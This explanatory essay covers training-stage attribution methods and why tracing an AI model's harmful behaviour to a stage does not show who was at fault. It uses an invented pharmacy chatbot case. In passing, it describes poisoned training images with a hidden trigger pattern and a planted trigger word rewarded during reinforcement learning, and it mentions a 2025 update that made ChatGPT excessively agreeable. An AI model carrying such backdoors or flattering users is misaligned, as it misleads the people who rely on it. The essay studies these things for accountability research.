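# Why tracing AI misbehaviour to a training stage does not show who was at fault

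## What an attribution result says, and what it leaves out

Training-stage attribution is the attempt to estimate how much one stage of an AI model's training contributed to something the finished model does. Developers train a large model in stages. In each stage, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each later stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. When the finished model misbehaves, an attribution result can narrow the search for causes to a single stage. Readers can easily mistake this result about the model for a judgement on the people who ran the stage.

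In an invented case, a company develops a chatbot, and a pharmacy chain puts it on its website. A customer who is already taking paracetamol asks whether she can add a cold remedy, and the chatbot says yes. The remedy also contains paracetamol, and the two together exceed the safe daily dose. The developer's engineers repeat the question 100 times and get the same unsafe answer 30 times. An attribution tool estimates that they would have got it 5 times in 100 if the company had skipped fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learned from example conversations. A manager reads this and asks who ran fine-tuning. One engineer prepared and started the run, but the estimate is about the effect of the stage and doesn't show that this engineer was at fault.

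### Who works on a model

Three kinds of work change a chatbot's parameters. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and updates based on a score, called the reward, make some kinds of answer more likely. A training stage is a set of parameter updates that an analyst treats as one unit. Developing a chatbot also involves five other kinds of work outside these stages.

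| Work | Who typically does it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data engineers, outside suppliers, lawyers | Which text to include and which to filter out |
| Labelling | Contract workers, subject experts, the staff who write their guidelines | What counts as a good answer |
| Pretraining | Large research and engineering teams | The size of the model, the mix of data, the length of the run |
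| Fine-tuning | A smaller team of engineers | Which examples the model imitates, and for how long |
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers and engineers, often from the same team | What the reward signal favours |
| Infrastructure | Hardware and systems engineers | How much computing time each run gets, which records survive |
| Evaluation | Test designers, safety staff, outside testers | Which behaviours to test, and what score is good enough |
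| Release | Managers, product staff, lawyers | Whether to launch, when, and with what restrictions |

In practice, the work is less orderly than the table suggests. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes developers who train many versions of a model, compare them on a measure they have chosen, and go back to earlier steps until one version passes. Often one group defines the task and another carries it out. These earlier decisions settle much of what the final run will do before it starts.

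Only pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can have a stage effect, because only they update the model's parameters. A bad labelling guideline therefore appears in an attribution result, if at all, as an effect of the stage that used the labels. A missing safety test changes no parameters, so it cannot appear in the result, even if it is the reason the unsafe chatbot reached the public.

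### The question and the warning

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) proposed asking which training stage is accountable for a model's behaviour in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They define the stage effect as the difference between the model's actual behaviour and how it would have behaved if the updates from that stage had not occurred. For the pharmacy chatbot, the effect is 30 minus 5, or 25 unsafe answers in every 100. Retraining the model without the stage would measure this directly but would be very expensive, so they developed the AA-Score (Accountability Attribution Score), which estimates the effect from records of the original training. They tested it on image classifiers and on a language model that detects toxic comments. They call its use on large models an open question, so the invented chatbot case goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

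Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary makes the manager's mistake easy to make. They formally define a stage's accountability as its causal effect on the final model. That is a legitimate technical definition, but most readers will take the word in its ordinary sense, and the paper's title and introduction also refer to credit and blame. In the impact statement, a closing note on the work's social consequences, Zhang and colleagues do warn against treating results as "definitive evidence of individual fault", since a stage may reflect many upstream choices about data collection, labelling, infrastructure and deployment constraints. They also worry that someone could disclose only the favourable results, and they recommend attribution as one component of a broader audit.

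One of their experiments shows why the warning matters. They trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately changing the labels on some of the images. The AA-Score correctly identified the updates that processed those images as harmful to the finished model. But the updates ran properly, and the same procedure with the right labels would not have done that damage. The error lay with whoever changed the labels, in this case the researchers, and the score contains no information about them.

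The word "definitive" still allows a weaker use of attribution results. A large stage effect is a good reason to examine the decisions around that stage first, and Zhang and colleagues similarly describe high scores as marking stages worth inspecting. But it is equally a reason to examine the decisions of everyone whose choices fed the stage. In the pharmacy case, that includes the person who wrote the labelling guideline as much as the engineer who started the run.

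### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that fine-tuning "was responsible" for the chatbot's advice may be making any of four claims.

The tool estimates whether the training stage made the unsafe answer more frequent. This causal claim is the one closest to the evidence, and it can be true even when everyone involved did their job well.

A person is at fault if they failed to act as others could reasonably expect, given what they knew and controlled. Suppose the developer's product team wrote a guideline asking for short, confident answers without warnings, and an outside labelling firm followed it in writing the example conversations. The engineer who ran fine-tuning may have had no reason to suspect the examples and no authority to replace them, or may have seen the problem and kept quiet, but the stage effect is 25 in 100 in both cases.

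Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for it and put its results right. Cooper and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee, that can demand explanations, pass judgement and sometimes impose sanctions. The accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. An organisation or a legislature may designate someone because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened, or their ability to pay. The head of the chatbot product can therefore owe the pharmacy chain an explanation even if they never worked on the training data.

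Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a negligence claim requires in common-law countries: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. Other kinds of liability require less. Under strict product liability, a producer can owe compensation for a defect without having been careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongs.

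Porter and colleagues divide responsibility slightly differently, into causal, role, legal-liability and moral responsibility, where role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. Their central point, which also applies here, is that causing an outcome is necessary for moral responsibility and, in general, for liability, but never sufficient for either.

Porter and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver had been negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She was the person closest to the crash, and the engineer who ran fine-tuning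 is exposed to blame in the same way when an attribution result points to that stage.

Some institutions have reacted by giving up causal language. NHS England advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, an earlier version of the same work, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reply that investigators cannot understand how a harm came about without talking about causes. They seem right, and the same applies to training stages. A developer that refused to ask which stage produced the unsafe advice would find it harder to remove.

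### The problem of many hands

It was hard to trace a harmful outcome to a responsible person long before machine learning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers were to blame the person at the top or everyone together, but he thought both distorted the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

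Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to the problem using oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks as examples. If investigators look only at individuals, they may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome. If they look only at the organisation, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson also borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between *a* cause and *the* cause. Many people's actions may be a cause of a disaster, but singling one person out as the cause, or as a leading one, depends on what we expected that person to do. An oil executive's failures may have contributed less to a spill than the rig crew's actions, and still deserve more emphasis if the executive neglected a duty. By the same reasoning, ranking training stages by the size of their effects does not rank people by blame.

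In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. (The others were excusing errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and software firms' refusal to accept liability for what they own.) She observed that the most visible causes of a mishap are often some distance from where anyone made a decision. She found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of it. The finished system depends on other systems, and all of it depends on hardware that can also fail.

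Nissenbaum also co-wrote a 2022 paper with Cooper and colleagues that restates the problem for machine learning. They point out that bias can enter with the choice of a dataset and grow when developers select among trained models, so no single step contains the whole error. Developers also build on pretrained models from other companies, each itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think that tracing such harms is a technical challenge researchers can meet. Stage attribution partly meets it. It can help establish which part of the process made a difference, but not who decided what that part would do. It may even make things worse for one group by making its role more visible than the others'.

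Investigators can go wrong by blaming the nearest engineer or by blaming nobody. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) suggests that engineers may see their job as the quality of a particular product, have little influence beyond it, and expect managers or legal staff to deal with wider harms, while the managers focus on products and revenue. These gaps in responsibility are wider between companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each firm can plausibly redirect blame to another, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that firms may take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

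*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a more useful standard, which allocates responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A stage effect is evidence only about contribution, and because it measures what a training stage contributed, an investigator still has to work out what each person contributed. Knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm need other evidence, such as guidelines, messages, contracts, test plans and records of who had the authority to refuse.

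### The order of the questions

Porter and colleagues recommend establishing causes before moving on to liability and moral responsibility, and the same order suits an attribution result. Each answer narrows the next question. Urgent repairs are an exception: the developer should stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice about medicines at once, whoever turns out to be at fault. For the rest, an investigator in the pharmacy case would ask:

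1. Is the estimate sound? The 25 unsafe answers in 100 come from an approximation, and the investigator needs some reason to trust it for this model and this behaviour.
2. What is the comparison? The tool compares the released chatbot with one that skipped fine-tuning. The manager may care more about a chatbot that went through fine-tuning with better examples.
3. Which upstream choices determined what the stage received and what it had to achieve, and who had the authority to make, change or refuse each of them?
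4. Did any of those people fall short of what others could reasonably expect, given what they knew and controlled at the time?
5. Who must now explain the failure, answer for it and put it right, first inside the developer and then among the developer, the labelling firm and the pharmacy chain, and does the law make any of them liable?

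## How a stage effect is estimated, and when to trust the estimate

Zhang and colleagues write the effect of a stage S, such as the fine-tuning of the pharmacy chatbot, as a difference:

effect of S = γ(θ) − γ(θ′)

Here θ is the full set of parameters in the finished model, and θ′ is the set it would have had if training had skipped every update in S and carried out all the others. γ (gamma) is a numerical measure of the behaviour. In the experiments, it is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a positive effect means that the stage helped. For the chatbot, γ might be the log-probability of the unsafe answer, so a positive effect would mean that the stage did harm. Anyone interpreting such a result needs to know whether a higher γ is good or bad, and how the analyst turned log-probabilities into a figure like 25 unsafe answers in 100.

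The developer has θ but not θ′, so the AA-Score has to estimate the difference.

### From one update to a whole stage

The calculation begins with a single update. The training software takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list of how much the model's error would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. It combines the gradient with each parameter's velocity, a running total of recent adjustments that carries the parameter on in the direction it has been moving. It then moves the parameters a short distance, set by the learning rate, η (eta). If the developer saved the parameters and velocities before and after the update, subtracting the earlier values from the later ones gives the exact change.

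It is harder to work out how much of that change remained at the end of training. Without the change, the next update would have started from slightly different parameters and computed a slightly different gradient, and so would every later update. The AA-Score tracks this difference by multiplying it, at each update, by a matrix built from the optimiser's settings and the curvature of the error, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

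With a single parameter and no velocity, the matrix is one number, 1 − η × curvature. If η is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, each later update multiplies the difference by 0.8, and about a tenth of it remains after ten updates. If the curvature is −2, the multiplier is 1.2, and the difference grows about sixfold over ten updates. Later training can therefore wipe out an early change or amplify it.

This gives an estimated difference for every parameter of the finished model. The analyst multiplies each difference by the gradient of γ, which is how much the behaviour would change if that parameter changed slightly, and adds up the products. The total is the estimated effect of one update on the behaviour. The AA-Score of a stage is the sum of these estimates over all its updates. Most of the work doesn't depend on the behaviour, so the analyst can reuse it to study other behaviours with little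 extra computation.

The method is a straight-line extrapolation. It uses the curvature along the path training took and assumes the curvature would be the same along the path without the stage. The two paths are close together if the stage is a single update, but may not be if it has many thousands of updates.

The full matrix has two rows and two columns for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. As a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each layer separately or looking at only some of the layers, which ignores interactions between layers. Their formulas also assume that the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Developers mostly train large language models with a different family of optimisers, the best known of which is Adam, so the formulas would need reworking for those models.

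### How closely the estimates match retraining

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on models small enough to retrain. They trained each model in three stages on different data and saved a copy, or checkpoint, at every stage boundary. To skip a stage, they went back to the checkpoint just before it and ran only the stages after the skipped one. They then compared the estimated and measured effects on each test example. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly across examples.

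| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: is this celebrity blonde? | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments: is this comment toxic? | Gemma 3, a language model with an added classifier | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays: is the heart enlarged? | DenseNet-121, an image classifier | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these figures are good, but the training runs were tiny. In the X-ray test, Zhang and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of the model, with 1,000 images and 40 updates per stage. In a separate test on language models with up to 410 million parameters, the stage had 20 updates, and the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. A commercial chatbot has far more parameters and goes through far more updates.

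The correlations are also limited to comparing test examples within one stage, while the manager wants to compare stages. If every estimate for pretraining were half its true size, the correlation for pretraining would still be perfect, but pretraining would look half as important as it is relative to fine-tuning.

This kind of error is common in related methods, which estimate the effect of removing training examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed large groups of examples and found correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 between predicted and actual effects. But the predictions tended to be too small, and the errors could be large. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compared the predictions of two widely used methods with the results of retraining and found that the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

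Ilyas and Engstrom's method computes the exact gradient through all of training. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, but the match worsened as they removed more, up to 20%. An exact gradient therefore doesn't remove the error that comes from extrapolating in a straight line. This matters for stage effects because skipping a stage means removing everything it did.

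There is better evidence that the AA-Score gets the direction of an effect right. Zhang and colleagues divided a single training run on CivilComments into ten stages and scored each for how much it had taught the model to rely on a misleading cue, the presence of religious terms in a comment. The model's reliance on the cue fell when they retrained it without the three highest-scoring stages, and rose when they instead left out the two stages with negative scores. A similar test on CelebA, where the misleading cue was gender, showed the same pattern. This may be enough to decide which stage to examine first, but the claim that fine-tuning added 25 unsafe answers in 100 is about the size of an effect and needs more support.

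The score is also weaker when the harmful examples are spread through the training data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on some poisoned images, which teach a model to give a chosen label whenever a hidden pattern appears. The score clearly picked out the poisoned images when they were in batches of their own, but it no longer separated harmful batches from the rest when every batch mixed poisoned and normal images. If the labelling firm's overconfident answers were spread evenly through the fine-tuning data, the score might still point to fine-tuning as a whole, but it probably wouldn't identify the bad examples. Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that score individual examples for such cases.

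### Why early stages are harder to measure

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of the estimate:

error ≤ ½ × L × D² × e^(2ηΛ(K − min S))

D is the total size of the stage's updates, so doubling D makes the limit four times as high. L depends on how abruptly the curvature and the behaviour can change. In the exponent, η is the highest learning rate used, Λ is the rate at which two nearby training runs can drift apart, and K − min S is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training.

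The exponent matters most. Suppose ηΛ is 0.001, so each update can widen a gap between two runs by about 0.1%. The exponential factor is then e², or about 7, for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end, and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for one that began 5,000 updates before the end. L also grows with the number of remaining updates. Pretraining is worst on all these factors, because it begins at the first update and makes the largest changes.

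These numbers shouldn't be read as a forecast. Zhang and colleagues don't measure Λ for any of their models, so nobody can use the formula to put an error bar on a real result. The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the published score. In the proof, the changes made during a stage are added together and only updates after the stage alter them, whereas in the score each change is also altered by the remaining updates in its own stage.

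Experiments support the general idea but not the exponential growth. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of a partly trained network, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single parameter was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Changes of the same size had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through. The gap between the copies did not grow exponentially, though, so the true error for early stages may be well below the limit. Late training is not always stable either, because some of the language models they tested were more sensitive during fine-tuning after more pretraining.

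An analyst who reports only the effects that can be estimated well will report mostly on late stages. Late stages are also easier to check. Checking the final stage requires no retraining, because the checkpoint saved just before it is already the model that skipped it, while checking an early stage means rerunning every stage after it. The people who did the fine-tuning may therefore be investigated partly because their work is the easiest to measure. An honest report would list the effect of an early stage as unknown when it is unknown, because leaving it out makes it look like zero.

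Estimates for later stages are not always more reliable than those for earlier ones. The CelebA correlations rise from stage to stage, and the CivilComments figures roughly fit that pattern, but the X-ray correlation is lowest for the last stage. Zhang and colleagues tested the X-ray model on images from three countries, and stage 3 had the lowest correlation on all three sets. Retraining noise can't be the reason, because the comparison model for a final stage is a saved checkpoint. The X-ray runs used a much higher learning rate than the others, which produces bigger changes and a bigger D, but the rate was the same in all three stages. The drop remains unexplained, and three small datasets are not enough to establish a pattern either way.

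### When the model writes its own training data

The AA-Score treats the data from every later stage as fixed. That is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, where the example conversations don't depend on the model. But if the pharmacy chatbot had skipped fine-tuning, it would have written different answers during reinforcement learning and so learned from different data.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, warn that scores which ignore this route can be far from the true effect, with errors that may compound from round to round. According to *RL-IF* (2026), existing attribution methods for reinforcement learning capture only part of an update's influence, because that influence can carry over into later rounds. The effect can also be defined by two different comparisons. One keeps the answers the model actually wrote, and the other lets the altered model write new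 ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that the two agree for fixed data but differ once the model shapes its own future data. A report on a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning should state which comparison it used.

In the most careful test in this area, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a set of tools called BehaviorTrace to find out whether attribution methods can identify the answers that taught a model a behaviour. The test needed a known cause, so Nautiyal planted one. A short round of supervised training taught a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the code word "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to some of the answers containing the code word. Earlier runs with a very similar set-up had shown that this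 kind of planted cause was real. Removing the rewarded answers and retraining made the behaviour less frequent by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing.

Nautiyal repeated the main experiment with three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The best attribution method correctly identified about 40% of the rewarded answers, compared with 9% for guessing. Nautiyal also tried a control that ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients and used no information about the code word. It identified about as many rewarded answers as the best attribution method, and slightly more on two of the three seeds.

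The reason is that the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and changes the model only when their rewards differ. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses had large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model changed a lot. Among the early steps in which it changed at all, none of the methods identified the answers that had received the bonus noticeably better than guessing would. They couldn't have done much better, because this part of the test gave every answer in a step the same record.

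Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the code word above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. These figures account for each answer's fluency, because the model had by then learned to produce the code word so readily that fluency alone predicted where it appeared.

| Seed | Direction of the gradient, compared with the planted behaviour | Size of the gradient alone |
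|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Anyone who had run only seed 1 would have concluded that the method could detect the behaviour and that gradient size didn't matter, the opposite of the conclusion from seed 0. Even for the seed 1 model, the result didn't hold when Nautiyal had it write new answers. The direction score dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing.

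BehaviorTrace does not show that the AA-Score fails. Nautiyal didn't test the score, and was looking for individual steps and answers, which is harder than comparing whole stages. The study also used only one small model and one planted word. One signal appeared on all three seeds, in the gradient of the code word alone rather than the whole answer, so better methods may be possible. But if the manager's report on the chatbot rests on one run with no control, it does not rule out the same mistakes.

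### Checks to demand before acting

The most useful check is a retraining test that skips the stage the result identifies. If fine-tuning was the chatbot's final stage, the engineers only have to load the checkpoint saved before it and ask the customer's question 100 times. If reinforcement learning came afterwards, they have to run it again from that checkpoint before asking. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test for harmful fine-tuning examples, which they filtered out before retraining. A developer that can't afford the test on the full model can run it on a smaller one trained in the same way, although this is weaker evidence.

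One retraining run is not enough to estimate a stage's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so removing data changes a range of possible outcomes rather than a single one. In one of its examples, removing a single data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A training stage could likewise make dangerous advice about medicines vary more between runs without making it more frequent on average. In Nautiyal's experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the code word in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

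Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much random choices in training affect the results. They trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with at least 20 seeds for each half. The variance between seeds was 0.19 and 0.39 times the variance between halves for two language models, and 3.43 times for an image classifier. By their formula, even a perfect attribution method for the classifier would show a correlation of only 0.48 with the results of single retraining runs, or 0.77 with averages over five. Zhang and colleagues give one correlation per stage with no range across seeds, so some of their lower figures for the first two stages may partly reflect noise in the retraining.

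Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish the effect of data on one particular model from its effect on the average model that the same procedure would produce. Retraining with several seeds estimates the average effect, but the pharmacy chain wants to know about the chatbot it used. The engineers should therefore retrain with the original seed and the original order of examples, as far as the records allow. They can then use other seeds to check whether the finding would hold for the next chatbot trained in the same way. The count of unsafe answers also has a margin of error, about 9 either way if 30 of 100 answers are unsafe. Asking the question more often reduces that margin but not the variation between training runs.

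The report should also include a control with no target behaviour, like Nautiyal's ranking by gradient size. For whole stages, the analyst can rank them by how much each one changed the finished model's parameters. If this ranking is the same as the one for the unsafe answer, the score may show only that fine-tuning changed the model a lot. The analyst can also run the tool on unrelated behaviour, such as the chatbot's answers about opening hours. If fine-tuning scores just as high there, the result is little evidence that it had a particular effect on answers about medicines.

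The next thing to vary is where one stage ends and another begins. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of stages as part of the question, and their score is a sum, so an analyst can divide or combine it at any update. This makes it easy to change which stage has the largest effect. Suppose the estimates for the chatbot were 25 unsafe answers in 100 for fine-tuning, 15 for a first round of reinforcement learning and 14 for a second. Fine-tuning has the largest effect if the two rounds count as separate stages, but combining them puts reinforcement learning first with 29.

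A stage's total score can also hide opposite effects. Zhang and colleagues divided a CivilComments run into ten stages, of which eight strengthened the misleading cue and two weakened it. A fine-tuning score of 25 could similarly combine 40 from the labelling firm's conversations with −15 from a set of safety examples, and whoever added the safety examples would share the blame for a problem they had reduced. The analyst should repeat the calculation with boundaries that follow changes of data source, reward and the team in charge, and report whether the ranking holds. The analyst should also check any split that matters by retraining, because the scores add up but measured effects may not when stages interact.

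All of these calculations need complete training logs. For the AA-Score, the logs must include the parameters, the optimiser's state and the settings throughout training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, saving all this made training an image classifier three to six times slower, but added only 10 to 20% to the time taken to fine-tune language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone. For a billion-parameter model, at four bytes per number, the gradients and velocities alone would take up about 8 gigabytes per update, or 80 terabytes for 10,000 updates. Many developers will have kept only occasional checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the missing parts from these, which adds another approximation that the report should disclose.

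Logs can also be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. Nautiyal's logs had kept only coded fingerprints of the model's answers, so the answer-by-answer analysis had to use newly generated answers. One of the training runs had also resumed without warning from an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed the files of the two. A simple check that training had finished would not have caught this. Nautiyal found it only by checking whether the run had started fresh and contained the expected number of answers. An investigator should ask for the same evidence about the chatbot, and for a list of any updates whose records are missing.

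## Choosing the comparison and dividing the effect between stages

Even if retraining confirms the estimated effect of a training stage on the pharmacy chatbot, the manager still has to know which alternative the stage was compared with. The same stage can have a large effect relative to one alternative and almost none relative to another.

The engineers widen their test from the one customer's question to a large set of questions about combining medicines. The chatbot gives unsafe advice in 12% of its answers. The engineers then train three other versions. The figures in this example are invented and assumed to be exact, so estimation error can be ignored.

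| What the engineers change | Unsafe answers | Difference from 12% | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| They skip fine-tuning | 2% | 10 points | Did the stage matter? |
| They redo fine-tuning with a corrected labelling guideline | 3% | 9 points | Did the guideline matter? |
| Another competent team redoes fine-tuning with the same inputs | 11.5% | 0.5 points | Did it matter who ran the stage? |

The stage effect is 10 points, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should have done, because the developer would not have released a chatbot without fine-tuning. A model without fine-tuning may ramble or fail to answer, and its rate of unsafe advice may be low partly because it gives little advice of any kind.

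The 9 points matter most to a manager who wants to prevent a repeat. If the product team had asked labellers in its guideline to check doses and ingredients, the same procedure would have produced a much safer chatbot.

The other team gets the same guideline, conversations, pretrained model, deadline and computing budget, and its chatbot is almost as unsafe. Nearly all of the harm would have happened no matter who ran the stage.

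Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports Hernán and Taubman's view that a claim about the deaths obesity causes is meaningless without a specific way of reducing weight, because exercise and liposuction may change mortality differently. The paper objects that under such a strict rule, obesity could no longer count as a cause. The rule is easier to follow in AI training, where engineers can specify exactly which updates, data and settings to change. They still need to do so, because even skipping part of training can be done in more than one way. In their retraining tests, Zhang and colleagues let the learning-rate schedule continue as normal when they skipped a few updates, but restarted it for the next stage when they skipped a whole stage.

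### Why the effects overlap

The three effects add up to 19.5 points, although only 12% of the answers are unsafe. A simple causal diagram shows why. Each arrow means a change in one thing can change the next.

```
labelling guideline → example conversations → fine-tuning → unsafe advice

↑

team that ran the stage
```

The guideline can affect the chatbot only through fine-tuning, so skipping that stage also removes the guideline's effect. The stage's effect of 10 percentage points therefore includes the guideline's 9. Fine-tuning with the corrected guideline raises the rate from 2% to 3%, and using the faulty guideline instead raises it from 3% to 12%.

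Attributing 1 point to the stage and 9 to the guideline is correct for one order of steps, but the reverse order gives a different and equally correct split. If the faulty guideline is introduced first, without fine-tuning, it has no effect because nothing passes it on to the model. Adding the stage then raises the rate by all 10 points.

The team's 0.5 points may overlap with the guideline's 9 as well. Perhaps this team trained the model on the example conversations three times, where another team would have done so twice. The extra pass would have done harm only because the conversations were bad, so it might have made no difference under the corrected guideline.

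Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, separate what a step adds from what it inherits. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. To isolate B's own contribution, which they call intrinsic, one asks how late C would have been if B had passed on the delay from A but added none of its own. Asking how late C would have been if B had arrived on time would also count the delay B inherited from A. They measure the intrinsic contribution by keeping the rule that links a step to its inputs and replacing only what the step itself adds with a random draw from its usual range. They use this to measure contributions to the uncertainty of an outcome rather than to its level, but the comparison with another team follows the same idea, since it keeps everything fine-tuning received and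 varies only what the team brought to it.

An analyst who leaves the guideline out of the diagram can't separate its contribution from that of fine-tuning. Janzing and colleagues describe three authors who each add a section to a document and pass it on. Someone who sees only the final version may credit the last author with all three sections. Similarly, the effect measured for the fine-tuning stage includes what the guideline contributed.

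The people who wrote that document also had different opportunities. If the opening section contains an error, the third writer can blame the first for writing it and the second for not correcting it. Janzing and colleagues treat what someone added and what they could have changed as two valid measures of influence. The engineer who ran fine-tuning added at most 0.5 points, but if she could have had the conversations corrected, she could have prevented about 9.

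### A swap between real models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, made comparisons of this kind with real language models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two collections of example instructions that the models' developers had used, with three random seeds for every combination of model and collection.

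For some biases, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would make fine-tuning look decisive. One test measures how much a model's judgement of an argument's validity depends on whether the conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo went from 0.04 before its original fine-tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models still scored positive. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

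The same pattern held across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the finished models by pretrained model and then by fine-tuning data, and measured how well each grouping separated them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, and grouping by data scored 0.028. Both scores are low because the groups overlapped a good deal, but only the first was statistically significant. The result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures.

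The experiment also gives some idea of how closely a model's biases are reproduced when another team redoes a stage. Itzhak and colleagues repeated each model's original fine-tuning and averaged the bias scores over three seeds. These averages correlated with the original model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They consider the original patterns largely preserved, though correlations of that size allow considerable differences. Some of these differences probably came from shortcuts, since the team fine-tuned with LoRA and cut one collection from 15 million examples to 350,000. A real difference of 0.5 points between two teams would be very hard to distinguish from such variation.

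### Dividing an effect between two stages

Suppose two training stages contributed to unsafe advice from another invented chatbot. Fine-tuning taught it to answer briefly and without warnings, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that agreed with the customer. The manager wants to know how much of the harm came from each stage. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | Harm requires both stages | Either stage is enough |
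|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 2% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4% | 40% |
| Both stages | 40% | 40% |
| **Leave-one-out effect of each stage** | **36 points** | **0 points** |
| **Shapley value of each stage** | **19 points** | **19 points** |

A stage effect is a leave-one-out effect, meaning the change in the outcome when the developer removes one stage and keeps the other. When the harm requires both stages, removing either one lowers the rate from 40% to 4%, so each has an effect of 36 percentage points. These effects add up to 72 points, although the two stages together raised the rate by only 38. OpenAI similarly said that the 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable may have combined several changes that looked beneficial separately but did harm together.

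When either stage alone is enough to produce the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. A manager who saw only these results might clear both teams, even though the rate would have been 2% if both stages had been removed.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, always add up to the total. The analyst adds the stages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each stage adds. If the harm requires both, fine-tuning adds 2 points when it comes first and 36 when it comes second, which averages 19. If either is enough, it adds 38 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, which again averages 19. For n contributors, the general formula is:

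share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

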